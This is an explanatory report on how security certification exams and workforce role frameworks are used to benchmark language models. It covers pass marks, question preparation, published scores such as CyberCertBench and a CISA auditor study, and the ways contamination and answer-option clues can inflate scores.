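# Security certification exams and workforce role frameworks as AI benchmarks

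## What security certifications and role frameworks are for

A security certification is a credential that an organisation awards to people who pass its exam in some branch of computer security. A role framework is a published catalogue that describes security jobs by their tasks, knowledge and skills. Employers use certifications to judge people, and they use role frameworks to describe the work they want done. AI researchers use both as benchmarks, or as material for them. A benchmark is a standard test for measuring and comparing AI systems. Researchers give exam questions to language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it), test whether models can break into practice machines like those in hands-on exams, and describe what models can do in terms of job roles.

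### What a certificate claims about a person

An employer hiring a penetration tester, someone who attacks a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do, usually can't watch the applicant work for six months before making an offer. A certification body instead tests the applicant for a few hours and vouches for their ability to do the job. The candidate normally pays the fee, but the credential is meant to inform employers. EC-Council says on its *Certified Ethical Hacker* page that the purposes of the credential (CEH) include setting minimum standards for ethical hackers and informing the public that holders meet them.

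That claim generalises from a small sample of behaviour on one day at a test centre to years of work across a whole field. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score, so the same score can be more valid for one interpretation than for another. A score of 80% on questions about network scanning may be good evidence that a candidate knows what the scanning tools do, but weaker evidence that the candidate could map an unfamiliar network to a deadline.

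The standard CEH exam has 125 multiple-choice questions and lasts four hours. An overview from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) classes it as a knowledge-based exam and lists nine domains, including reconnaissance, web applications, cloud computing and cryptography. If EC-Council spread the questions evenly, each domain would get about 14.

The CEH exam has no single pass mark (the lowest score that passes a human candidate). EC-Council keeps several versions of the exam, tries each on a sample group, rates the difficulty of every question and then sets a separate pass mark for each version, anywhere from 60% to 85%. A candidate with 70% could therefore pass one version and fail another. A researcher who tests an AI model on CEH-style questions from elsewhere and counts 70% as a pass is using a threshold that EC-Council never set for those questions.

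EC-Council also sells a separate practical exam, the kind in which candidates must break into, defend or repair working machines. According to EC-Council's *Certified Ethical Hacker (Practical)* page, it lasts six hours and consists of 20 challenges on live virtual machines, which are software copies of computers running real programs. Candidates scan networks, attack web servers and break into systems. The pass mark again falls between 60% and 85%, depending on the version. The practical exam mentioned most in this report is the OSCP, from the training company OffSec, which requires candidates to break into machines.

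EC-Council presents the practical CEH as the next step after the written one, and people who hold both can call themselves CEH Masters. The company has commercial reasons to sell two exams, but the arrangement would make little sense if the written exam already showed whether somebody could do the work. EC-Council's marketing is less precise on this point than its exam structure. *Build Your Career with the World’s Most In-Demand Ethical Hacking Certification!*, a marketing page for an older version of the course, says the CEH proves to employers that EC-Council has evaluated the holder's "knowledge and skills".

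Practical exams also have sampling problems. Twenty challenges cover fewer topics than 125 questions can, and the candidate knows that the examiners have left something to find, which a tester working for a real client doesn't. But a practical exam gives much more direct evidence of ability, because the examiner sees the candidate do a version of the work the employer cares about.

### Jobs as lists of statements

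Certification bodies start from an exam and leave employers to work out which jobs it fits, while role frameworks start from the jobs. The best example is the NICE Framework, which the US standards agency NIST publishes as a common language for describing security work. NIST set the framework's structure in a special publication (NIST, 2020) and keeps the contents in a separate catalogue that it revises more often.

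The NICE Framework is built from task, knowledge and skill statements. NIST (2025) defines a task as work that must be done, and knowledge and skill statements as descriptions of what a person must know or be able to do to complete it. A work role is a job description made up of these statements. In March 2025 the framework had 41 work roles in five categories. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) added a role in supply chain risk and brought the total to 2,211 statements, made up of 962 tasks, 693 knowledge statements and 556 skills.

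The role nearest to penetration testing is Vulnerability Analysis. Its holder, according to CISA's *NICE Framework Task statement ID*, an entry in the US cybersecurity agency's online index, assesses systems and networks for departures from acceptable configurations or policy. CISA lists the role's statements in full, and one of each type gives the flavour:

- Task T1091: "Perform authorized penetration testing on enterprise network assets"
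- Knowledge K0956: "Knowledge of penetration testing tools and techniques"
- Skill S0543: "Skill in scanning for vulnerabilities"

Breaking into systems (T1091) is one of 15 tasks in the Vulnerability Analysis role, and others include preparing audit reports and checking whether an organisation's policies comply with regulations. *NICE Framework v2.2.0*, a reference sheet drawn from NIST's spreadsheet, also lists 63 knowledge statements and 18 skills for the role, so about two thirds of it consists of things to know. An exam could therefore cover most of the role without asking anyone to carry out a task. Of the role's 96 statements, 59 also appear in the Defensive Cybersecurity role, so a match on individual statements doesn't identify a single role.

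NIST wrote the framework for career planning, training and hiring, and its statements don't come with tests or pass marks. "Skill in scanning for vulnerabilities", for example, doesn't specify how large the network is, how long the scan may take or how many weaknesses the person may miss. NIST has cut some of the vaguest statements, including "Skill in allocating resources", which it dropped from the 2026 release as overly broad. But finding out whether someone has a particular skill still requires a separate measurement, such as a certification exam.

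### How the Pentagon connects the two

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has the most explicit system for linking certifications to roles, known as 8140. It uses the department's own catalogue, the DoD Cyber Workforce Framework, whose entries also consist of tasks, knowledge and skills, plus abilities. Under the previous system, 8570, the department sorted jobs into broad categories and levels and asked for an approved certification at each (CyberExperts Editorial Team, *DoD 8140 Certification List (2026)*, 2026). DoD's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023) replaced this system with rules for each work role.

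The department assigns every cyber position a primary work role and, where necessary, up to two more, each at a basic, intermediate or advanced level. The person in the position must then meet two qualifications. The first, the foundational qualification, normally requires one of a relevant education, an approved training course or an approved certification, though experience can substitute in limited cases. The second is qualification on the job, which must cover all the relevant content of the role and include, where applicable, a formal period of supervised work. Civilian employees and service members have nine months to complete the first and twelve to complete the second.

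To add a certification to the approved list, someone nominates it to a management board for a particular role and level. If the board votes to proceed, an independent reviewer compares the certification with the role. At least 70% of the content must align with the role's core tasks, knowledge, skills and abilities, and then the board votes again. One certification can be approved for many roles. CompTIA, another certification body, advertised approval for eight of its certifications across 31 work roles.

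The 70% figure measures overlap between two lists of content, not how often certificate holders succeed at the job or how hard the exam is. Core content can also omit tasks an outsider would expect. DoD's *541 Vulnerability Assessment Analyst Career Pathway*, which covers the department's counterpart to the NICE role above, lists penetration testing as an "additional" task rather than a core one. If the board applied the threshold to that document's core tasks, a certification could in principle meet it without covering penetration testing.

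When the department's own staff earn a certificate, they move on to an on-the-job evaluation by a supervisor. Contractors must hold the foundational qualification when they start, but they need to complete the on-the-job part only if a DoD component requires it and the contract provides for it. For some contractors, a certificate may therefore be the only formal evidence the 8140 rules require.

The department has recently moved toward testing people on practical work. In June 2026, it approved a certificate that qualifies people for three defensive work roles and is earned through practical exercises in investigating and responding to attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Hack The Box Training and Exercise Platform Earn DOD Approvals*. In *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, Vincent (2026) reported that Mark Gorak, a senior official in the department's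 information office, wants to put applicants in a cyber range, a closed network built for practice, and test them on everything the role requires. "I want to know if you can do the job today," Gorak said, adding that education and 30 years of experience were irrelevant. Applicants would be allowed to use AI, under a time limit meant to make it necessary.

### Why the same score means less for a model

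Credentials are an imperfect guide to what people can do, as Gorak complains, but they are still a guide, largely because of how people learn.

*A Framework for Mapping Organisational Workforce Knowledge Profile in Cyber Security* (Nautiyal and Rashid, 2024) profiles each employee using four sources: qualifications and certifications, training, past experience and current job duties. People who have one of these tend to have the others. EC-Council, for example, generally admits candidates to the Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) exam only if they have two years' work experience in information security or have attended its official training, and its *Certified Ethical Hacker v13* course includes 221 hands-on labs. An exam question about the right option for a quiet network scan tests only recognition, but it is reasonable to infer that a candidate who answers correctly has run such a scan, because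 people who can answer the question usually have relevant training or experience.

People can also pass a certification exam without having the skills it is meant to test. Some cram, and some memorise an exam dump, a public collection of questions said to come from real exams, with answers supplied by users. Employers accept this risk because they hope such candidates are a minority, and because an interview or a probation period catches some of them.

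A language model resembles someone who crammed for the exam more than someone who learned on the job, at least where its ability comes from text. It can learn which command suits which situation from manuals, textbooks, forum arguments and published accounts of attacks, without ever having typed the command and seen it fail. Its training data may even contain the test questions or their solutions, which is known as contamination. Either way, a model's correct answers don't imply practice as a person's often do. A high written score still shows that the model can answer questions of that kind, but inferring hands-on skill from it requires separate evidence that the two go together in models.

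Models can still have the practical skill. Developers can train them on practical tasks as well as on text, and by late 2026 the strongest models succeed at hard practical tests. But a written score is an unreliable measure of that skill, and can understate it as well as overstate it. A model with a modest score on exam trivia might be good at breaking into machines.

A certificate also gives employers some assurance, beyond the test result, that the holder will behave ethically and keep their knowledge current. EC-Council can revoke the CEH from a holder who violates its code of ethics, and holders must earn continuing education credits to renew it every three years. Neither requirement applies to a model that answers the same 125 questions correctly.

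A model by itself only produces text, so testing its practical skill directly requires a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the output, and the model writes its next command based on that output. A model that uses tools in repeated steps toward a goal is called an agent. Researchers test agents in a practical environment, a set of deliberately vulnerable machines or networks that may or may not copy a named exam. Scores from these tests reflect the model and scaffold together, so the same model can do better or worse with a different scaffold.

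The testers hide secret strings, called flags, on the target machines to mark progress. An agent that retrieves a flag has proved that a stage of the attack succeeded. This makes grading quick and hard to dispute, and it suits the part of the job that T1091 describes. The same work role also calls for audit reports, which can't be graded with flags, so somebody has to read them to judge their quality.

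## How written certification questions are given to models, and what models score

A program can grade a multiple-choice written exam by comparing each answer with a key, whereas an audit report needs a human reader. This makes multiple-choice questions the easiest part of a certification to turn into an AI benchmark. An early example, Noever and Ciolino's *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset* (2023), has questions for 1,149 certifications, in fields from security to wine tasting.

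### From an exam question to a score

The procedure is much the same from one study to the next. An invented question in the style of the CEH exam shows how it works:

> A tester has permission to examine a client's server and wants to list its open TCP ports without completing any connections. Which Nmap option should the tester use?
>
> A. -sT
> B. -sS
> C. -sU
> D. -sn

Nmap is a program for mapping networks. The correct answer is B, which makes Nmap send the message that opens a connection, note the server's reply and stop before the connection is complete. Option A completes the connection, C looks for a different type of port, and D only checks whether the machine is reachable.

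Some researchers take questions like this one from official material, and others take them from exam dumps, as Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) did for *CyberCertBench*. People who post on dump sites often copy from one another, so the Nmap question might appear three times, once with its options in a different order. Keppler and colleagues removed near duplicates as well as exact ones. If the copies stayed in, a model that knew the answer to the Nmap question would earn three marks for it.

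Next, researchers remove questions that won't fit the format, which can be a large part of an exam. Keppler and colleagues dropped questions that had a reference image or asked the candidate to drag items into place. *Can LLMs Assist Computer Education?* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, started with 380 practice questions for the CCNA, a networking certification from the equipment maker Cisco, and kept 199 after excluding those with images. It also cut a Chinese professional exam from 200 questions to 122. A model's score therefore covers only the questions that work as plain text, while human candidates must also answer the kinds that were removed.

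Someone then has to check the answer key. Keppler and colleagues reviewed every question by hand, corrected doubtful answers from authoritative documentation and discarded the questions they couldn't settle. If one copy of the Nmap question gives A as the answer and another gives B, for example, Nmap's manual shows which is correct.

The researcher now builds the prompt, the text that the model receives. In five-shot prompting, which Keppler and colleagues used, the prompt begins with five other questions from the same field, each with its correct answer, and ends with the question the model has to answer. The examples show the model what kind of reply the grader expects, and they may also help it answer correctly. *Assessing Large Language Models in IT Systems Auditing* (Żytniewski and Pańkowska, 2025), in a review of earlier work on factual recall, mentions an experiment in which adding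 examples to the prompt produced up to twice as many correct answers. Two studies can therefore report different scores for the same model on the same questions if only one of them included examples.

A program then has to find the chosen letter in the model's reply. This is easy when the reply is just "B", but harder when it is "A half-open scan is the right choice here, so B." A crude program that takes the first standalone capital letter will record the answer as A and mark it wrong. Such mistakes penalise models that give wordy replies, and a careful researcher reads a sample of replies to catch them.

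Models can also give different answers to the same question. Keppler and colleagues dealt with this by setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero. Żytniewski and Pańkowska asked every question five times and kept the most common answer, whereas a human candidate gets one attempt. Voting makes the result more stable, but it also changes what the score means. A model that picks the right option on 60% of attempts will pick it at least three times out of five about 68% of the time, so voting somewhat raises the score when a model favours the right answer and lowers it when the model favours a wrong one.

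Grading is by exact match, with one mark for the correct answer and none for anything else. A model that guessed at random on the Nmap question would be right a quarter of the time. The grading is harsher on questions with more than one correct option, because Keppler and colleagues gave a mark only if the model chose all of the correct options and none of the wrong ones. A random guess has a one in six chance if the question asks for two options out of four, and a one in 15 chance if it says "select all that apply", since there are 15 possible answers. A set with many such questions will produce lower scores even if the facts it tests are no more obscure.

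The final score is the number of marks divided by the number of questions, and researchers usually compare it with a pass mark. Keppler and colleagues used 80%, reasoning that certifications such as Cisco's typically set theirs at around that level.

### ChatGPT and Bard on the CEH exam

In 2023, researchers at the University of Missouri and Amrita University in India gave questions from the CEH exam to ChatGPT and Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini. ChatGPT scored 80.8% and Bard 82.6%, according to Government Technology's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini Pass Ethical Hacking Exams*. Prasad Calyam, who directs a cybersecurity centre at Missouri, said both had passed.

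In this procedure, unlike the one above, the researchers asked "are you sure?" whenever a chatbot answered incorrectly, and recorded its reply. Government Technology describes the two percentages as "cumulative accuracy", which suggests that they include answers corrected on the second try, but the article doesn't state this explicitly or give the number of questions.

If second tries did count, they could have raised the scores a lot. On a question with four options, a chatbot that drops its wrong answer and picks at random from the other three will be right a third of the time. On that assumption, ChatGPT's 80.8% would correspond to about 71% on the first try, and Bard's 82.6% to about 74%. The real first-try scores could be higher or lower, depending on how often the chatbots changed their answers and how well they chose. No certification body tells human candidates which answers to reconsider,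 but the researchers asked the follow-up question only after wrong answers, so it could raise a score and never lower it. If they had also asked it after right answers, the chatbots might have abandoned some of those.

Whether a score passes the CEH exam also depends on the version, because pass marks range from 60% to 85%. Scores of 80.8% and 82.6% are above most of that range but below the top. The lower first-try estimates would still pass some versions.

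The researchers also asked the chatbots to explain every response and rated the explanations for comprehensiveness, clarity and conciseness, which a letter-matching program can't do. Both chatbots did well. One question was about a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts the communication between two systems, and both chatbots explained the attack and suggested protections. Calyam thought the tools could help people who need a starting point before they consult an expert, but worried about the wrong answers, since a company that follows bad advice may believe it has fixed a problem when it hasn't.

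The study is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that by late 2023 general-purpose chatbots had learned enough security vocabulary to do well on CEH-style questions. Because of the second tries, it isn't a good baseline for measuring how much models have improved since.

### CyberCertBench

Keppler and colleagues, who work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, provide a much more detailed picture. They tested 45 models on four sets of certification questions, 437 in all, chosen to run from general knowledge to specialised knowledge:

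- **Cisco** (200 questions) covers networking and basic security. Some of it is specific to Cisco, but Cisco's equipment is so common that its terms are familiar across the industry.
- **Fortinet NSE** (141 questions) covers how to configure and manage the products of Fortinet, a company that sells firewalls and other security equipment.
- **Fortinet ICS/SCADA** (43 questions) covers the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as power grids and water plants. Despite the company's name, most of these questions are about general concepts.
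- **ISA/IEC 62443** (53 questions) covers a series of formal standards for securing industrial systems, including its exact terminology and the phases of work that it prescribes.

The newest models in the study date from 2025. Its results for eight of the 45, in percent, are as follows.

| Model | Cisco | Fortinet NSE | Fortinet ICS/SCADA | ISA/IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5 | 61.7 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
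| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 89.5 | 62.4 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 59.6 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.5 | 61.0 | 83.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.5 | 53.2 | 88.4 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 82.0 | 62.4 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0 | 51.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.0 | 41.8 | 74.4 | 37.7 |
| *Models at 80% or above, out of 45* | *14* | *0* | *23* | *1* |

On the Cisco questions, the best models comfortably exceed the assumed pass mark. On Fortinet NSE, no model comes close to passing, and the top score is 62.4%. On ISA/IEC 62443, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes, with 43 of 53 answers correct, the minimum needed to reach 80%. The runners-up got 41, so the single pass deserves little weight. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a later model from the same company, got 39.

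GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 134 Cisco questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 171. On Fortinet NSE, the number of correct answers rose only from 73 to 75, even though the general capabilities of OpenAI's models had improved greatly over those several years.

Keppler and colleagues think the cause is probably training data. The web has a lot of material about general networking and security, but much less proprietary documentation and fewer formal standards. A model can't recall a default setting that wasn't in its training data, however well it reasons. This explanation fits the pattern across the four sets fairly well, including the good scores on the conceptual industrial questions.

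Question format may also contribute. Keppler and colleagues describe the hardest Fortinet NSE questions as long scenarios that require candidates to select several options, and exact-match grading penalises those most. Repeating the test with Fortinet's manuals in the prompt could separate the two explanations. If scores rose sharply, most of the shortfall would be due to missing memorised detail, which matters less in practice because engineers, and models with the right tools, can consult the manual. If scores stayed low, the problem would be applying the information.

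Keppler and colleagues say that frontier models have reached "human expert level" in general networking and security, but their test doesn't support a claim that strong. They used the 80% pass mark as their human baseline and didn't give the questions to any human experts. A pass mark is a poor guide to what an expert would score, and this one was set for the real exam, which includes diagrams and drag-and-drop items, whereas the test used 200 text questions that people chose to post online. Certified Fortinet engineers might also find the 141 NSE questions difficult, particularly as people tend to post the questions that surprised them. The Cisco result does show that the best models of 2025 could answer the large majority of text questions at this level without looking anything up.

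General security benchmarks leave even less room to tell models apart. Keppler and colleagues also ran CyberMetric80, a question set drawn from standards and research papers. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 95% on it, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 100%. On the computer security questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, the highest score was 91%.

### Bigger models, newer models

Larger models generally did better on the certification questions, but size has become a poor guide to performance across model generations. Qwen3 14B, which has 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), averaged 69.7% across its four certification scores, while Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion, averaged 69.6%. These averages give the 43-question set as much weight as the 200-question set. If every question counts equally, the larger model leads by about two points, mostly because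 it did better on the Cisco questions.

Newer models don't always score higher. Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged less than its predecessor, Gemma 2 27B, and Meta's Llama 4 models didn't improve on Llama 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranked first overall for almost a year until Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it. Keppler and colleagues conclude that a lot depends on each generation's training data. This is plausible, although they can't inspect that data for most of the models they tested.

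### What makes a question hard

Keppler and colleagues made a harder "PRO" version of the benchmark to better separate the best models. They gave every question to three small models (Ministral 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) and removed those that at least two models answered correctly. This cut the Cisco set from 200 questions to 91, Fortinet NSE from 141 to 86, ISA/IEC 62443 from 53 to 29, and Fortinet ICS/SCADA from 43 to 14.

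Every model scored lower on the PRO version, and the weaker models dropped the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 lost relatively little, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 25 percentage points. Ministral 3B fell from 62% to 18%, largely because it was one of the three models used to select the questions. A question was kept only if at most one of the three answered it correctly, so their average score on the new set can't be much above 33%.

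The filter also discards some hard questions as easy. If three models guess at random on a question with four options, at least two will be right about 16% of the time, so the filter would discard roughly one in six such questions. The PRO version is useful for ranking strong models, but an 80% pass mark isn't meaningful on it, because a certification body wouldn't set an exam by removing the questions that weak candidates can answer.

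Keppler and colleagues also tried to explain difficulty in words. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of models that answered it correctly and sorted each set into hard, medium and easy thirds. Then they showed GPT-5 a sample of questions from each third and asked it to describe what distinguished them. Its descriptions, combined over several runs, are easy to believe:

- Easy questions ask for a single well-known fact, such as the purpose of a web application firewall.
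- Medium questions ask the candidate to apply a rule, for example to shorten an IPv6 address.
- Hard questions depend on the details of one vendor's product or one standard, such as which of Fortinet's routing rules takes precedence, or which activities belong to the "assess" phase of ISA/IEC 62443.

Keppler and colleagues tested whether these descriptions work. They gave GPT-5 the descriptions, along with questions it hadn't been given when writing them, and asked it to sort the questions into the right third. They scored the results with F1, which penalises both putting questions in the wrong group and leaving out questions that belong in a group. The combined descriptions averaged 39.0% across the four certification sets and the two general benchmarks, compared with about 33% for random sorting.

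That is a weak result. The average rises to about 45% on the four certification sets alone, without the general benchmarks, where so many questions are easy that the thirds barely differ. But GPT-5 also wrote descriptions without being told which questions were hard, and these averaged about 41% on the same four sets, so knowing which questions models got wrong added three or four points. The margins are also uncertain, because the smallest set would leave only about nine questions for the test, and scores on it varied by some 13 points between runs.

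There is a further complication, which Keppler and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 was explaining the failures of models like itself, on a Fortinet set where it got nearly half the questions wrong. It may misjudge why a question is hard for the same reason that it can't answer it. The better evidence that vendor details and formal standards cause trouble comes from the scores themselves. On the hardest third of the Fortinet NSE and ISA/IEC 62443 questions, even the largest models stayed below 40%, and on the latter extra size hardly helped. (Some of this is by construction, since the hardest third consists of whatever models got wrong most often.)

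### The auditor exam

CyberCertBench uses questions from the public, whose answers its makers had to correct. Żytniewski and Pańkowska, of the University of Economics in Katowice, Poland, started with better material, 146 official questions for the Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) exam. The professional association ISACA runs this exam, which is unrelated to the US agency called CISA, for people who check whether an organisation's computer systems are secure and properly managed. The questions cover areas such as the audit process, IT governance and the protection of information.

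The seven models averaged 81.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 tied for the top score of 88.4% (about 129 of 146 questions correct), and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lowest at 70.3%. Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter model, did almost as well as much larger models, as small models also did in CyberCertBench.

These percentages don't translate directly into a pass or a fail. ISACA reports results on a scale from 200 to 800 and requires 450, according to *Reflections on Preparing for the CISA Exam* (2025), a blog post by a successful candidate. A score of 450 on that scale doesn't correspond to any fixed percentage, so we can't say whether a model with 81.8% has passed. A person who passes also needs five years of relevant work experience before ISACA grants the certificate.

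Żytniewski and Pańkowska tested for a known tendency of language models to choose option A when unsure. The correct answer was A for 25.3% of the questions. When Phi 4 and Llama 3 70B answered incorrectly, they chose A 11.7 percentage points more often than that. But a model with the average score makes only about 27 errors, so the gap is about three extra As. When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered incorrectly, they chose A slightly less often than 25.3% of the time. A researcher could test whether position matters by shuffling the options and asking again.

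All seven models got the same four questions wrong, and those questions are more informative than the average scores. One asked which form of evidence an auditor would consider most reliable. Every model chose a confirmation letter from an outside source, but the official answer was the result of a test by an external auditor. Another asked how an auditor would detect unauthorised changes to programs in live use. Every model chose analysing system logs, but the official answer was compliance testing, which means checking whether people follow the required procedures.

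Żytniewski and Pańkowska suggest that the models focus on technical solutions at the expense of audit procedure, and lean too heavily on written sources. They may be right, but GPT-4.1's defence of the logs is hard to dismiss. Logs can show who changed a program and when, it argued, whereas compliance testing only checks whether the controls are working. Somebody with no training in ISACA's way of thinking could easily agree. (The explanation came after the answer, so it may not reflect how the model actually arrived at it.)

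A question of this kind tests whether the candidate knows which answer the profession considers best. This is reasonable for future auditors, who will have to work by those conventions, but it makes a wrong answer poor evidence that a model misunderstands computer systems. The same problem appears outside security. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) also examined questions that no model got right, and recommended that exams give enough information for a clear and justifiable choice.

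In the auditor study, Żytniewski and Pańkowska had planned to test eight models, including Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but those two gave identical results. When they asked the company that provided access, it said it had retired Gemma 2 and was silently sending their questions to Gemma 3. A researcher who had tested only Gemma 2 would have published Gemma 3's score as Gemma 2's.

### Scores for the newest models

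Searches in December 2026 found no published results on the CEH, the CISSP (a broad credential for experienced security staff) or CompTIA's entry-level Security+ for models released in the second half of 2026. CyberCertBench and the auditor study both appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2025 and earlier. The software testing study gave 1,171 questions from 30 exams to 60 models, including some slightly newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.5, but software testing is a different subject.

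One likely reason for the gap is that developers no longer learn much from general written questions. When a model scores above 90% on Cisco questions, a gain of a few more points could come from better knowledge, a different prompt or a handful of questions with disputable answers. The strongest models of late 2026 are unlikely to do worse on such questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Current models' scores on Fortinet NSE are harder to predict, and finding out would require running the test again. The top score of 62.4% comes from 2025 models working from memory, so it doesn't establish a limit on what current models know. But OpenAI's models barely improved on those questions between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5, so general progress alone doesn't guarantee a higher score.

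## Why a written score can mislead even about knowledge

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 91.5% on the Cisco questions may overstate how much the model knows about networking. Keppler and colleagues collected the questions from exam-dump sites such as ExamTopics, which are public and can be scraped for training data, so the model may have seen some of the questions and their answers before the test. This is the best-known way a written score can mislead, but there are several others.

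### Questions the model has seen before

Suppose a dump site has the Nmap question from the previous section with "Correct answer: B" underneath. A model trained on that page may learn to produce B in response to that wording, whether or not it has learned what the Nmap option does. It would then get that question right but might fail one that asked for the same fact in different words.

Exam questions are especially likely to appear online because people share them to study. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and often found the ones from real exams on flashcard and tutoring sites. Of the questions they sampled from MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark, they found 45% online. Ten models averaged 85% on those questions and 75% on the rest. Memorisation could explain the gap, but so could well-known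 material being both easier and more likely to end up on a flashcard. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, the models did slightly worse on the questions found online, and removing those questions didn't change the models' ranking.

A more direct test is to reword the questions and see whether the score falls. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* is a good recent example, though only two of its 30 exams are about security. Of its 60 models, only a version of GPT-5 from August 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash reached the 65% pass mark on every exam. For each of these two, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and changed them in six ways:

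- They replaced words with synonyms.
- They added one irrelevant sentence.
- They added several irrelevant sentences.
- They reordered the options.
- They added more wrong options.
- They replaced all the options with wrong ones and added "none of the above".

On the 515 changed questions, GPT-5 scored 93.6% and Gemini 3 Flash 91.5%. The starting score was 100% by construction, so the drops were 6.4 and 8.5 percentage points.

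Those figures probably overstate how much rewording would lower the score on a whole exam, because rewording can also turn wrong answers into right ones, and a test that uses only questions the model first answered correctly can't detect that. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had asked the original questions again. "None of the above", which caused 12 of GPT-5's 33 errors, changes the task as well as the wording, since the model has to detect that the right answer is missing. Replacing words with synonyms is a cleaner test of memory. GPT-5 missed three of about 86 questions reworded this way, and Gemini 3 Flash missed eight.

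Even if we take the full drop at face value, it isn't large. GPT-5 answered about 84% of all 1,171 questions correctly. If it lost 6.4% of those right answers and gained none, it would score about 79%. It would still pass 28 of the 30 exams, failing only the two on testing games and gambling products, which it had only just passed.

But the test may also change the questions too little to expose memorisation. In one example, the researchers changed "Which of the following statements is true for feature phones?" to "Which of the given claims is true for feature phones?" A model that had memorised the original would very likely recognise the new version. The drop in score is therefore better evidence that small changes in wording can cause errors than of how much the model memorised.

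New questions are a stronger test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends writing tasks after the model's training cut-off, the date when its training data ends, and treating scores on public benchmarks as an upper bound. But if new certification questions cover product features released after the cut-off, the model will fail them because the features aren't in its training data. New questions therefore need to test facts from before the cut-off.

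A researcher can also test directly for memorized questions. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used an exam for Ukrainian judges whose questions and answers became public in July 2024, hiding one of the wrong options and asking models to fill it in. Knowledge of the law can be enough to work out the right answer, but the examiner invents the wrong options, so reproducing one suggests that the model has seen the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the missing option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly ends before the questions came out, did so in 1.0%, although it refused most of the requests.

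Keppler and colleagues report no test of this kind, but no model scored above 62.4% on their Fortinet NSE questions, which came from the same sort of site as the Cisco ones. If the models had memorised the dumps, they should have done much better. Memorisation could still have raised the Cisco score, because Cisco's exams are more popular and their questions have probably been copied to many more pages.

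Developers can reduce contamination by filtering benchmark text out of their training data. *MiST* (2026), a project to train models for security work, compared its training text with the benchmarks it planned to use and removed overlapping records. The comparison set contained about 467,000 distinct 13-grams, which are runs of 13 consecutive words or word fragments. This method catches copies but not paraphrases, and outsiders can't use it on a commercial model whose training data is secret.

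### Answering without the question

Even a model that has never seen a question may be able to pick the answer from the options alone. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options for each of 11,990 questions from the judges' exam and left out the question. The model chose correctly 38.3% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Each set of options appeared eight times in random order. The model was right all eight times on 1,419 sets, while random guessing would be expected to achieve this on fewer than one.

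Removing the questions that one model can guess may still leave many that a better model can guess. Ovcharov removed those that Haiku had guessed at least five times out of eight, which left 8,128. GPT-5.6 then answered 51.5% of those correctly, still without seeing the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%.

Most of the weaker models did no better than their preference for certain answer letters would predict. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 29.2% looks like slight skill, but the model chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Shuffling the options deals with that problem. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) gives a security example in which models often got a question about local authentication wrong once the correct answer moved to another position. But shuffling doesn't help when the content of the options gives away the answer.

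Some multiple-choice questions contain crude clues to the correct answer. In the first draft of *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), the correct answer was the longest option in over 55% of questions. Lengthening 136 wrong options to hide this pattern only reduced the share to 43%. The word "always" also appeared 49 times in the draft, only in wrong options.

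The evidence on security questions is thinner. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 questions from WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help an attacker. The correct answer was the longest option in about 12 of them, compared with seven expected by chance. Others could be guessed from the question itself. For example, the correct answer to a question about the purpose of a software testing tool's "-max_len" flag was that it sets the maximum length of a test input.

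*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone, to measure how much of this information they contain. The model reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. This shows that the options contain clues, but not that an ordinary model uses them when it can also read the question.

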